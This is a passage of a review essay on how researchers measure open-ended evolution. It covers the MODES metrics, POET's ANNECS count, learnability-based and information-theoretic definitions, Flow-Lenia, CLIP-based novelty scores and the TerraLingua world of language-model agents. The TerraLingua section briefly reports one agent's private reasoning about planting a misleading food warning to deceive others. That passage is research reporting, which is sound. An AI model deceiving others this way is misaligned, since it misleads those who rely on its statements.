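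Of the metrics, complexity differed most between the environments. Without logic tasks, it rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, probably because shorter code copies itself faster. The programs became fitter as they became simpler. With logic tasks, complexity was still rising at the end. Efficiency was an advantage there too, but a program that performs many tasks efficiently needs complicated code. Dolson and colleagues report that these results agree with earlier measurements of complexity in Avida, which is a good check on the metric.

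The rise in complexity is weaker evidence about the long run. Dolson and colleagues argue that complexity can grow without bound only if the environment always offers new information, and Logic 9 contains only nine tasks. The code might keep improving for a very long time after programs have mastered all nine, but the tasks give no obvious reason to expect complexity to keep rising.

The ecology score was low in all the Avida runs, though slightly higher than in most of the NK landscapes. Neither environment has more than one niche, so Dolson and colleagues suspect that the higher score is noise from the varying length of generations. The small positive score could therefore be mistaken for evidence of an ecology that probably wasn't there.

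### What the metrics cannot tell apart

A shadow subtracts the effects of chance, while the persistence filter only reduces them. Dolson and colleagues see this mainly as an advantage of the filter, because drift plays a real part in evolution and can, for example, carry a population through a slightly worse genotype to a much better one. But the high-mutation NK landscape shows the disadvantage of leaving some effects of chance in. The metrics work with either method. Dolson and colleagues recommend comparing the filter with a shadow and suggest that it may be worth using each in turn.

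MODES also cannot separate all the activity classes. Classes 2 and 3b, for example, both have bounded diversity and continuing novelty, and differ only in whether mean activity keeps growing. MODES does not measure how long components have lasted, so it gives the same result for both. It also cannot distinguish a system without adaptation from one where selection preserves old components but nothing new appears.

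Comparing change with the number of components does help with one weakness of the activity statistics. A system in which three of five genes never change can pass even Channon's median test. If each gene counts as a component, change in that system can never exceed 2, although five genes are present. The low ratio of change to components would show that most of the system is not changing. If selection were transforming every component, Dolson and colleagues would expect change to roughly equal the number of components, or to be somewhat smaller because not every component changes in every interval.

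### Fitting curves instead of judging by eye

The classes also require a decision about whether diversity is bounded, and most researchers have made it by looking at a graph. Dolson and colleagues consider this potentially misleading and recommend fitting mathematical models to the data, as Taylor and colleagues had suggested. A simple model with a ceiling is

$$f(t)=\frac{ct}{t+b},$$

which approaches $c$, and one without a ceiling is the power law $f(t)=ct^p$ with $p>0$. The researcher finds the model that fits best and calls the statistic bounded if that model has a finite limit.

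This rule changes the meaning of "unbounded" as well as the way to test for it. Diversity that grows as the square root of time is bounded under the 1998 definition but unbounded under the best-fitting-model rule. A system could therefore be reclassified from class 2 to class 3 without behaving differently.

The looser rule suits the ecology metric, which could hardly satisfy the old one. If a system gains components at a steady rate and all are equally common, its diversity is unbounded by either definition. Its ecology is the base-2 logarithm of the number of components, which is 3 bits for eight components and only 10 bits for 1,024. This entropy can grow in proportion to time only if the number of components grows exponentially.

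A weakness of curve fitting is that the answer depends on which models the researcher includes. It is still better than judging by eye, because others can repeat the fit, add a model and see whether the answer changes. Dolson and colleagues did not report a fit for the rising complexity in Logic 9, where it would have been useful. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged their curves from the Tree of Life Simulation by eye and wrote that a more systematic method would be beneficial. Fitted models might have settled some of the eight runs they called unclear.

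### Later uses, and whether the metrics only work in Avida

In the clearest use of the MODES framework, Lisa Soros applied a preliminary version to Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their own colours. Successful circles settle there and become part of the coloured background for later ones. Soros measured change and novelty by counting new species. She assessed ecology using the number of species and images of the world, and complexity using the number of elements in the network that controls a circle.

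She then removed three features of Chromaria in turn: the requirement to find a matching place, the way new types create new places to match, and the circles' control over their own movements. According to Dolson and colleagues, the results were strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three to sustain change and novelty. MODES is meant for experiments like this. But Soros's complexity measure was a weak point, because a network, like a genome, can grow by gaining elements that do nothing.

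Later papers describe MODES in different ways. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists it among the more comprehensive metrics of open-endedness. Moreno and colleagues cite it as an advance in defining open-endedness, although they judged novelty in DISHTINY by watching videos. Packard and colleagues are too generous when they describe the metrics as estimates of how much evolutionary "space" is available to a system. Dolson's team does speak of change potential and novelty potential, but the formulas count components that have already appeared and persisted, and do not estimate what a system could still produce.

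López-Díaz and colleagues make the sharpest criticism of MODES in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, writing that it applies only to specific systems and that some of its metrics "only make sense in AVIDA". Taken literally, this is wrong, because all four metrics gave interpretable results on NK landscapes, which have no programs or instructions, and Soros adapted the framework to coloured circles. The change, novelty and ecology metrics require a filter and a rule for deciding when two components are the same.

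The complexity metric is more demanding because its recommended form requires a genome that researchers can edit one site at a time and a way to measure fitness after each edit. Avida meets these conditions particularly well, as does DISHTINY, where Moreno and colleagues similarly disabled instructions one by one. When fitness depends on an organism's neighbours, the result may depend on which neighbours are present during the test. Dolson and colleagues also allow other measures of complexity, so researchers can still apply the toolbox to systems without editable genomes.

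The broader complaint has more substance. The persistence filter needs descendants, so it cannot work on the Boolean networks that López-Díaz and colleagues study, which do not reproduce. The metrics are also hard to apply to living populations, for practical reasons. Dolson and colleagues explain how they could apply to Lenski's *E. coli*, where rising fitness indicates change and strains that live on different resources indicate ecology, but they do not calculate them. They concede that complexity is much harder to measure in bacteria, whose genomes have millions of sites to test.

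Some researchers doubt that any such toolbox can succeed. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* reports a 2024 argument by Stepney and Hickinbotham that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined in advance. They would rather study the mechanisms behind open-endedness than quantify it. But studying mechanisms can also require measurement, as it did when Soros investigated which ones mattered in Chromaria. Researchers can still use a measure that fails on a truly open-ended system to find out why most existing systems stagnate.

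The argument is stronger for major transitions. If programs in Avida began to reproduce only in groups, MODES might register new genotypes or more informative sites, but none of its four metrics would identify the group as a new kind of individual.

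## POET and the definition of novelty by what an observer can learn

Researchers at Uber introduced POET in 2019. Unlike Avida's Logic 9, which has a fixed set of nine tasks, POET generates new tasks while it trains agents to solve them. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot.

### How POET works

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, start each run with a flat course and an untrained agent, a small neural network that moves the robot's hips and knees. POET then repeats three steps:

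1. It copies courses whose agents already do well, and randomly changes the height of stumps and stairs, the number of stairs, the width of gaps or the roughness of the ground.
2. It trains every agent on its own course by trying 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifting the network towards the ones that score best.
3. It tests agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

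An agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves its course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. A new course joins the population only if its first agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. When the population is full, POET removes the oldest courses. The courses evolve through mutation and selection, while the agents mostly improve through training.

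The third step can produce a better agent than continued training on a single course. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along without standing up. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, the standing agent returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffler. After further training it scored 349, while the shuffler scored 309 with the same amount of training.

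When Wang and colleagues switched these transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. Training new agents directly on three of POET's difficult courses also failed, with best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling.

### Counting the courses that POET invents and solves

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle within fixed limits. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacles with a second neural network that sets the height of the ground at every point. This network can gain new parts by mutation, so in theory it can produce any landscape.

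POET is designed to favor new courses that differ from earlier ones, but with free-form landscapes it could no longer measure that difference by comparing stump heights. Enhanced POET instead compares how the agents rank on each course. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first where there are high stumps. A course that puts the agents in an unfamiliar order probably poses a new kind of challenge. This comparison requires no knowledge of the obstacles, but on the original obstacles POET needed about 82% more training steps with it than with the hand-made comparison to reach the same range of difficulty.

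Wang and colleagues also introduced a count of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including those no longer active.
- POET later solves it.

The reasoning is that a system has stopped producing new challenges if its existing agents can already meet every challenge it generates, and that impossible challenges should not count.

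In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost linearly until the runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. These are medians of five runs, each of which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. In 2020 Wang and colleagues called the Enhanced POET result the most open-ended demonstration by an algorithm to date. They attributed the slowdown to the courses getting harder and taking longer to solve, and expected the count to flatten eventually because a world of obstacle courses is limited.

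"Enhanced POET" attributes the original version's plateau to its small set of obstacles. That is plausible, but the enhanced algorithm also compared courses in a new way and had a stricter rule for transfers. Running it with the old obstacles and reporting the count would have separated these effects.

The straight line may also partly reflect how often POET tries to add courses, which is once every 150 iterations, or 400 times in a run of 60,000. As long as it admits a limited number each time, the count cannot grow faster than linearly, however inventive the system becomes. The count may also include courses that an agent could already solve, if Enhanced POET kept the original POET's score limits. Under those limits, a new course could pass with a first score of up to 300, although 230 was enough to solve it.

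Uber's announcement of the work, *Enhanced POET* (2020), presents the count as a general way to monitor open-ended systems. But the count applies only to systems that produce both problems and solutions, and it measures how difficult a problem is rather than whether it is a new kind of problem. A slightly higher stump adds as much to the count as the first stump did, if the agents find it hard and later get over it. Channon's growing strings raised the same problem.

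### Novelty and learnability

In POET, whether a course counts as new depends on what the agents have learned so far. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to any system that produces a sequence of artifacts and any observer who tries to predict them. The observer could be a person or a learning algorithm.

Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss, meaning the size of the error when they have seen the first $t$ artifacts and predict artifact $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is novel if

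$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any time $t$ and pick any later artifact. Some artifact after that one must be even harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The more of the artifacts before a given one the observer has seen, the better they must be able to predict it. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions.

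Three simple systems that produce numbers show how the conditions work. Each uses a fair coin, with heads worth +1 and tails worth −1.

- The settling system adds each flip to the previous number until artifact 4, then repeats that number forever.
- The noisy system outputs the flips themselves.
- The wandering system adds each flip to the previous number and never stops.

The loss is the squared error. The observer predicts the average of the numbers seen so far for the noisy system, and the last number seen for the other two.

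| System | Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Settling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Settling | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Noisy | 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Noisy | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Wandering | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wandering | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wandering | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty requires the loss to rise from left to right, and learnability requires it to fall from top to bottom within each system. The settling system isn't novel, and after artifact 4 there is nothing left to learn either. The noisy system is learnable, because a longer history gives a better estimate of the average, but it isn't novel, because its later numbers are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues likewise classify a television showing random static as learnable but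 not novel. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it can be novel, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

The wandering system meets both conditions, even though it is only a running total of coin flips. The definition therefore excludes pure noise but not accumulated noise, such as drift in evolution.

The same thing happens with a string of 100 bits that flips one random bit at each step, without selection. An observer who last saw the string $n$ steps ago can do no better than predict that it hasn't changed, and will get an average of $50(1-0.98^n)$ bits wrong, which is one bit after one step, about nine after ten and about 43 after a hundred. The average keeps rising without ever reaching 50, and it is always lower for an observer who saw the string more recently. By this definition, the string is open-ended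 forever, even though it adapts to nothing.

Hughes and colleagues write that POET qualifies because mutation produces unpredictable courses, which makes it novel, and because each mutation is small enough for a course's ancestors to be a good guide to it, which makes it learnable. Both reasons apply equally to the drifting string.

Hughes and colleagues answer that the observer's choice of loss determines what is interesting. An observer who predicts only the string's fitness would find nothing new, because its fitness never changes. This rescues the definition, but the choice of loss then has to exclude uninteresting novelty, as the neutral shadow did in Echo and Geb. They require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, which at least prevents the observer from choosing a loss to get a desired result.

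### How the answer depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show how open-endedness depends on the observer's ability. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs, so the system is not open-ended for the mouse. An engineering student finds the designs surprising and learns from them. An alien who already knows everything about aircraft understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

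The same applies to programs that learn Go by playing against themselves. An observer who knew the perfect strategy and judged the programs by their results against it would never find them novel. An average player would be surprised early in training but would at some point stop learning from the program's moves. An expert could keep learning for longer. (Hughes and colleagues also build a safety argument on the need for people to keep learning from such a system.)

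Whether a sequence is learnable also depends on the observer's memory. A person could read Wikipedia in a sensible order and keep finding surprising articles that earlier ones had prepared them to understand. Once they begin to forget, having read more articles may no longer help. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. A reader with a better memory would still find the same sequence learnable.

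Hughes and colleagues used a similar argument in 2024 to conclude that a language model trained on a fixed data set is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. It may seem open-ended to people because they cannot remember all the data. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on new data weakens this argument, so it leaves open whether models that continue to learn from their own interactions are open-ended.

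Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion game tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. Someone who watched for only a week would have had no reason to expect the plateau. Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month.

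Two researchers who fix the same observer and loss can run the same test and should get the same result, so this dependence does not make the definition arbitrary. Hughes and colleagues also raise the possibility that all sufficiently good learners would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, but leave the question open. For the drifting string, two equally capable observers would permanently disagree about whether it is open-ended if one predicted its bits and the other its fitness.

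### Why a finite run cannot confirm "always"

A run of 1,000 artifacts can neither confirm nor refute novelty, which requires every artifact to be followed by one that is harder to predict. The run doesn't show whether a harder one would follow the last artifact. Learnability is easier to refute, because one case in which a longer history doesn't improve prediction is enough. But even if learnability holds for all 1,000 artifacts, it may fail for the next.

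Limiting the claim to a time horizon does not solve the problem. If the harder artifact must arrive before the horizon, no system qualifies, because no harder artifact follows the last one. If it may arrive later, the observer has not seen it yet. Finite open-endedness is still a useful idea, but it needs a looser condition, such as a rising trend in the loss.

Testing even the finite part takes a lot of work. With 1,000 artifacts, there are 499,500 pairs of $t$ and $T$, and a researcher must freeze the observer's knowledge at 999 different times. This is possible with a learning algorithm but not with a person, who cannot return to an earlier state of knowledge. The formulas also use average losses, which the researcher can estimate only by repeating the run.

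Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version of learnability, in which extra history may fail to help with some small probability $\delta$. This seems necessary in practice, since one irrelevant Wikipedia article would violate the strict version. They also suggest asking people or language models to judge novelty and learnability. Researchers have since used AI models to measure the simulated worlds Flow-Lenia and TerraLingua. A more modest test would be to freeze a few copies of a learning algorithm during the run and check whether their losses on later artifacts keep rising. Fitting curves to those losses would help show whether the rise is levelling off.

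### Measuring the information needed to do better

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without gaining any information that improves its performance. The wandering system is a simple case, since it meets the novelty and learnability conditions although nothing in it improves.

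Their alternative applies to bandits, a class of problems named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, which depends on something unknown about the environment, written $\theta$. Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of an average reward $\rho$ as the least information about $\theta$ that an agent needs in order to earn it:

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

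Here $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$, and $I(\theta;A)$ is how much information about $\theta$ the choice of action reflects. The infimum is the least information about $\theta$ needed to earn at least $\rho$.

If one of eight slot machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, choosing blindly earns 1/8 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which machine pays, which is 3 bits of information. The bit-equivalent is therefore 0 bits for a reward of 1/8 and 3 bits for a reward of 1.

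An environment is open-ended under this definition if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent up to time $T$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. The agent must keep finding information and using it to make better choices.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that most standard bandits are not open-ended. With $K$ possible actions, identifying the best one takes at most $\log K$ of information, so the bit-equivalent has a ceiling. This holds even if a single try reveals a reward to infinitely many decimal places, because most of that infinite information doesn't help the agent choose. Having infinitely many unrelated actions is not enough either, because after $T$ tries an agent has sampled at most $T$ of them, so the bit-equivalent grows no faster than $\log T$.

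They then construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit", which can be pictured as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% are worth turning on. At each step the agent turns on a finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. An agent that knew the first 100 values could turn on only the positive ones and earn about 8.3 per step on average. Knowing the next 100 would add another 8.3, and so on.

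Ordinary learning methods fail in this environment. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a random guess for each hidden value from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guesses were true. With infinitely many untested switches, infinitely many look good by chance, so the method never produces a valid action. Restricting it to a fixed number of switches caps what the agent can usefully learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the method succeeds if the number of switches it considers grows on a suitable schedule, and that no agent can do better than growth in proportion to time.

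The environment is still open-ended in a variant where each reward is either 0 or 1, so open-endedness doesn't require reward to grow without limit. The agent needs more and more information for ever smaller gains, so a learner that is open-ended in this sense may soon improve too little for a user to notice.

This definition excludes the drifting string, which earns no reward. But it covers only bandits, in which actions do not change the environment, so it doesn't yet apply to POET, whose courses change as its agents improve. Zhu and Van Roy name the extension to changing environments as the next step. The definition is also hard to apply to Geb, which has no reward.

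As in the 1998 activity classes, growth slower than linear in time doesn't count, even if it never stops. A system can also pass the test without producing new kinds of things. Every switch in the insatiable bandit works like the one before it, so its endless novelty is only exploratory in Taylor's terms.

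## Flow-Lenia and TerraLingua, measured with AI models

Bandits have rewards and the programs in Avida have genomes, so researchers know what to measure. Flow-Lenia, a simulated world of flowing matter, has no separate organisms to count. TerraLingua, a world of language-model agents, has individuals to count, but its novelty is mostly in the texts they write, and nobody could list every kind of text in advance. Some researchers therefore use measures that require little knowledge of the system, such as the size of a video file. Others have an AI model look at the pictures or read the logs.

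### Matter that carries its own rules

Flow-Lenia descends from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of on-off squares that follow one fixed rule. In Flow-Lenia, each square holds an amount of matter, and the total never changes. At each step, the program calculates an affinity for each square from the matter around it, and matter flows towards higher affinity. A spreading effect keeps the matter from piling up in one place.

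Each portion of matter also carries a list of numbers, called its local rule, that is used in the affinity calculation. Portions with different local rules therefore behave differently in the same world. When such portions flow into the same square, a mixing rule determines which local rule the square gets. The program occasionally adds random noise to the local rules in some area of the grid. Local rules can therefore mutate and spread much as genotypes do, even though there are no births.

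### Non-neutral activity

*Flow-Lenia* (2025) treats each distinct local rule as a component and describes two ways to measure its activity. Count-based activity grows at every step by the amount of matter that carries the rule, so a rule that dominates a static world keeps gaining activity. Non-neutral activity, which Droop and Hickinbotham introduced in 2012, grows only when a rule's share of the matter grows. For Flow-Lenia, researchers calculate it as

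$$EA=\sum_t\sum_i\bigl[\max\{0,\ p_i(t)-p_i(t-1)\}\bigr]^2$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the share of matter that carries rule $i$ at measurement $t$. A rule that grows from 20% to 50% of the matter between two measurements adds $0.3^2=0.09$. It adds nothing while it stays at 50% or shrinks.

Squaring makes small changes count for very little, which reduces the effect of drift but doesn't remove it. In a population of 1,000 individuals split evenly between two equally fit types, random reproduction alone adds about 0.00025 per generation. The formula also doesn't require anything new to appear, so in MODES terms it measures change rather than novelty. If two rules keep alternating between 40% and 60% of the matter, one of them gains 20 percentage points at every measurement, which adds 0.04 to the total for as long as the run lasts.

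The result also depends on how often researchers measure. If the same rise from 20% to 50% is spread evenly over three measurements, it adds $3\times0.1^2=0.03$ instead of 0.09.

In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Thomas Michel, Marko Cvjetko and colleagues used non-neutral activity to compare mixing rules, running each one five times for 500,000 steps. Their own "negotiation rule" produced the most activity. It favours a local rule when more matter carries that rule into the square and when the rule has a high affinity for its surroundings. The ranking was the same whether they measured activity every 250 steps or every 5,000.

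Averaging the incoming local rules produced almost no activity, because nearly every square gets its own blend and none of these blends spreads. On a 512 by 512 grid, this mixing rule would probably have ranked first by a simple count of components, so non-neutral activity is clearly the better measure here.

### What the search for varied worlds found

Flow-Lenia has too many settings to try by hand, and random settings often lead to similar worlds. Michel's team therefore used a curiosity-driven search. It starts with random settings and records several measurements for each run. It then picks a random combination of measurement values as a goal, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, and runs the simulation again with that run's settings slightly altered.

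The search used seven measures. One was non-neutral activity, and another was the size of an MP4 video of the run, as a stand-in for complexity. The other five were entropies of the final distribution of matter at different resolutions. With the world divided into four blocks, for example, the entropy is 0 bits if one block holds all the matter and 2 bits if all four hold equal amounts. Comparing the entropies at different resolutions shows roughly how large the clumps of matter are.

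To see how much variety the search had found, the team divided the range of each of the seven measures into five parts and counted the combinations that at least one run had reached. The curiosity-driven search reached 576 of the $5^7=78{,}125$ combinations, and random settings reached 205. Many of the rest may be impossible, since entropies at neighbouring resolutions tend to rise and fall together. The curiosity-driven search was still finding new combinations when it ended.

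This is good evidence that the search works, but not evidence of open-endedness. The search aims directly at variety in these seven measures, so it should beat random settings on them. The variety is also between runs, each only 10,000 steps long. In the videos, the team saw some worlds where one local rule took over, and others where large patterns appeared to feed on smaller ones.

They then reran 40 of the worlds on six grid sizes and for seven run lengths, up to 320,000 steps. Total activity rose with grid size, which is unexpected for a measure based on shares. Four independent copies of a world side by side would have four times as many gains, but each share would be a quarter as large and each squared gain a sixteenth, so the total should fall to a quarter. The published values were probably calculated from amounts of matter instead of shares. That would also explain why the team divided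 them by total mass, as well as by run length, to compare worlds of different sizes.

After this correction, activity was generally lower in larger worlds and longer runs. Within a run, it rose quickly at first and much more slowly later. Because activity is a running total, it can never fall during a run, so only the slope of its curve shows whether a world is slowing down.

Like other compression-based measures, the video measure has the weakness of scoring disorder highest. Many worlds began chaotically, settled into large stable patterns, and in very long runs broke up into chaos again. The videos compressed best in the middle stage, when the worlds were most organised.

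On the largest grid, several worlds formed coherent patterns bigger than an entire grid of the original size. None of the seven measures was designed to detect such patterns, and the researchers noticed them by looking at images. Meanwhile, the coarsest entropies had become nearly identical for all worlds and no longer distinguished them. The researchers don't know whether the patterns last, because even 320,000 steps may be too few for the largest worlds to settle.

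### Using a vision-language model to score novelty

People can't watch thousands of simulation videos, so Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to review some of them in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. Their method, ASAL, uses a vision-language model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers so that similar content gets similar lists. ASAL can search for simulations that match a description, keep producing new-looking images over time, or differ from one another as much as possible. Kumar and colleagues tried it on five kinds of simulation, including Lenia, and report finding previously unseen lifeforms.

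A follow-up by four researchers in London turned the second kind of search into a score. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, compare each frame of a simulation with all earlier frames, using a model called CLIP:

$$\text{score}(T)=1-\max_{T'<T}\ \text{similarity}(T,T')$$

Suppose a frame has similarities of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.91 to the three frames before it. Only the closest match counts, so the score is $1-0.95=0.05$. If the frame were identical to any of the three, that similarity would be 1 and the score would be 0. The score therefore penalises worlds that cycle, whereas non-neutral activity does not.

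Baid and colleagues used the score to test an extension of ASAL. A second AI model, Gemma-3, takes a video of the current Lenia simulation and generates a new target in words. ASAL then adjusts the simulation's settings until its frames match the words as closely as possible, and the process repeats for eight rounds. One version aims for only the newest target, and the other for the whole list so far. Each version ran from nine starting prompts, such as "a caterpillar" and "a pepperoni pizza".

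| Version | Average score | Average change from first to last round | Prompts where the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest target only | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 7 of 9 |
| All targets so far | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 5 of 9 |

Baid and colleagues conclude that the first version increases diversity, because its average gain is more than two standard deviations above zero. But the ±0.004 is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. The nine individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.013 and range from −0.012 to 0.027. With only nine prompts, the average gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for a difference between the two versions is weaker still, since a single prompt, "an extraterrestrial life", accounts for most of that difference.

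Longer optimisation is also a simpler explanation for any gain. The first round has had 2,000 steps, and the last round builds on 16,000. Running plain ASAL for 16,000 steps on the first prompt would show whether the new targets matter.

### What the image score leaves out

CLIP compares single, low-resolution frames, so it doesn't measure movement directly. Two simulations that pass through the same images in a different order can have very different dynamics but similar scores. A pattern that changes twice as fast will probably score higher without producing anything more, because the closest match to a frame is usually the frame just before it. As with non-neutral activity, scores are comparable only if researchers use the same interval.

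CLIP's output also depends on how the program draws the world. If two local rules have the same colour, CLIP can't detect when one replaces the other, and a drifting background colour could look like novelty. The CLIP score probably handles noise better than the video measure, because one frame of random static looks much like the next. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would still do very well, because the score doesn't test learnability.

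Another problem is that CLIP both guides the search and scores the results. A search that runs for thousands of steps may find images that score well because of CLIP's quirks, and CLIP's own scores wouldn't reveal this. Gemma-3 also has biases. Starting from the pepperoni pizza, it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence", which has nothing to do with pizza. Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data associates Lenia with biology. They report no comparison of the scores with human judgments, so it is unclear whether a person would notice a difference of 0.01.

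### Agents that leave texts behind

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, keeps its AI observer out of the simulation. Its world is a 50-by-50 grid with scattered food, and it starts with 20 agents. A 32-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 controls each agent. An agent loses one unit of energy per step, gains energy by eating, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can move, give energy, steal energy, or spend 50 units to produce a child, and it can broadcast a message to nearby agents. Children inherit personality traits, such as dominance and openness, with random changes.

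Agents in *TerraLingua* can also write texts, called "artifacts", and leave them on squares, where others can read, change, carry or destroy them. Artifacts can outlast their writers. Because the language model never changes, they are the main way knowledge can build up over generations.

At step 2,603 of one run, an agent wrote an order for everyone to report to a "command hub". About a hundred steps later, other agents were writing manifestos for freedom, and by step 2,790 a new text contained a threat to destroy unauthorised collaboration.

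### How Claude read the runs

After each run, versions of Anthropic's Claude analysed the record. To measure novelty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all the earlier texts and scored each new one from 0 (fits an existing pattern) to 5 (no meaningful overlap with anything before). The researchers averaged five scores for each text. A reminder to note hazards near food got 0.4, while "This area is under my control", written at step 4, got 4.8.

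To measure accumulation, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 look at what each writer had seen, remembered and thought, and pick out the earlier texts that had influenced the writer's new text. The model gave each link a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept links of at least 0.7 when they measured the longest chain of ancestors. A chain of 50 has 50 links in a row, each connecting a text to an earlier one it builds on.

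The researchers measured complexity without Claude, by combining the rarity of a text's words, its compressed size, the depth of its grammar and how badly GPT-2, an older language model, predicted it. Gibberish would score high on all of these except the depth of grammar. A text of random letters would do extremely well, because a word that never occurs in Wikipedia gets the highest possible rarity.

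Claude also read the logs of agents and groups and tagged events with labels such as "altruism", "deception" and "division of labor", supporting each tag with exact quotations, as required. In one log, an agent left a sign warning that the south had little food, and wrote in its private reasoning that it aimed to mislead others and keep the path clear. Such acts were rare. In most conditions agents cooperated a great deal, which the researchers attribute partly to how developers train language models.

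### What changed between the conditions

The researchers ran a baseline called Core and seven variations, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table leaves out the variation without personality traits. A dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a chart.

| Condition | Difference from Core | Average length of run | Texts per agent | Highly novel texts | Longest chain (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
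| Core | Baseline, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 175 |
| No Motivation | Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | – | 152 |
| Creative | Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | – |
| Long Memory | Agents receive the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.84 | – | 200 |
| Abundance | Plenty of food and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 102 |
| Artifact Cost | Each text costs 10 energy | – | – | 0.98% | – |
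| Inert | Agents can't perceive texts once written | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 51 |

Agents in the Creative condition wrote the most and died out fastest, because they neglected food and had few children. Their texts were also the most complex, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.68 in Core and 0.60 in Inert. The researchers argue that open-endedness requires persistence, long chains and rising complexity as well as novelty. By this standard, they consider Core the best condition.

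They are right to distrust the novelty figures, which depend heavily on how long a run lasts. The first texts in a run have no earlier ones to repeat, so "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at step 0. Suppose a run produces ten highly novel texts among its first 1,000 and none after that. The highly novel share is 1% if the population dies out after those 1,000 texts, but only 0.2% if it writes 5,000 in total. Short runs may therefore explain part of the high figure for Abundance, although the Creative runs were even shorter and had a low share. The paper reports novelty for whole runs and not over time, so it doesn't show whether any population was still producing new kinds of text at the end.

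The chains are better evidence, mainly because Inert provides a comparison. Agents in Inert could not read one another's texts, yet the longest chain averaged 51. Some of those links may be real, since agents could pass on ideas through messages and remember their own texts, and others may be Claude's mistakes. Core's chains were more than three times as long, even though its populations died out sooner. An agent takes at most 100 actions in its life, so if the links are correct, a chain of 175 must include texts by at least two agents.

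Long Memory fits the researchers' account less well. They write that giving agents more history did not improve cultural development. It did shorten the runs and reduce the number of texts per agent, but it also produced the longest chains in less than half the time. The paper's main comparison doesn't show this because it divides each chain's length by that of the longest chain in the same run.

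These conditions lack a neutral shadow. DeepSeek learned from human writing and could produce manifestos and wikis before the run began, so such texts are new only to the run. The researchers could have asked the same model for thousands of short texts without placing it in a world, and had Claude score those too. Only novelty beyond that level would be evidence that the world contributes something.

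### How reliable the readings are

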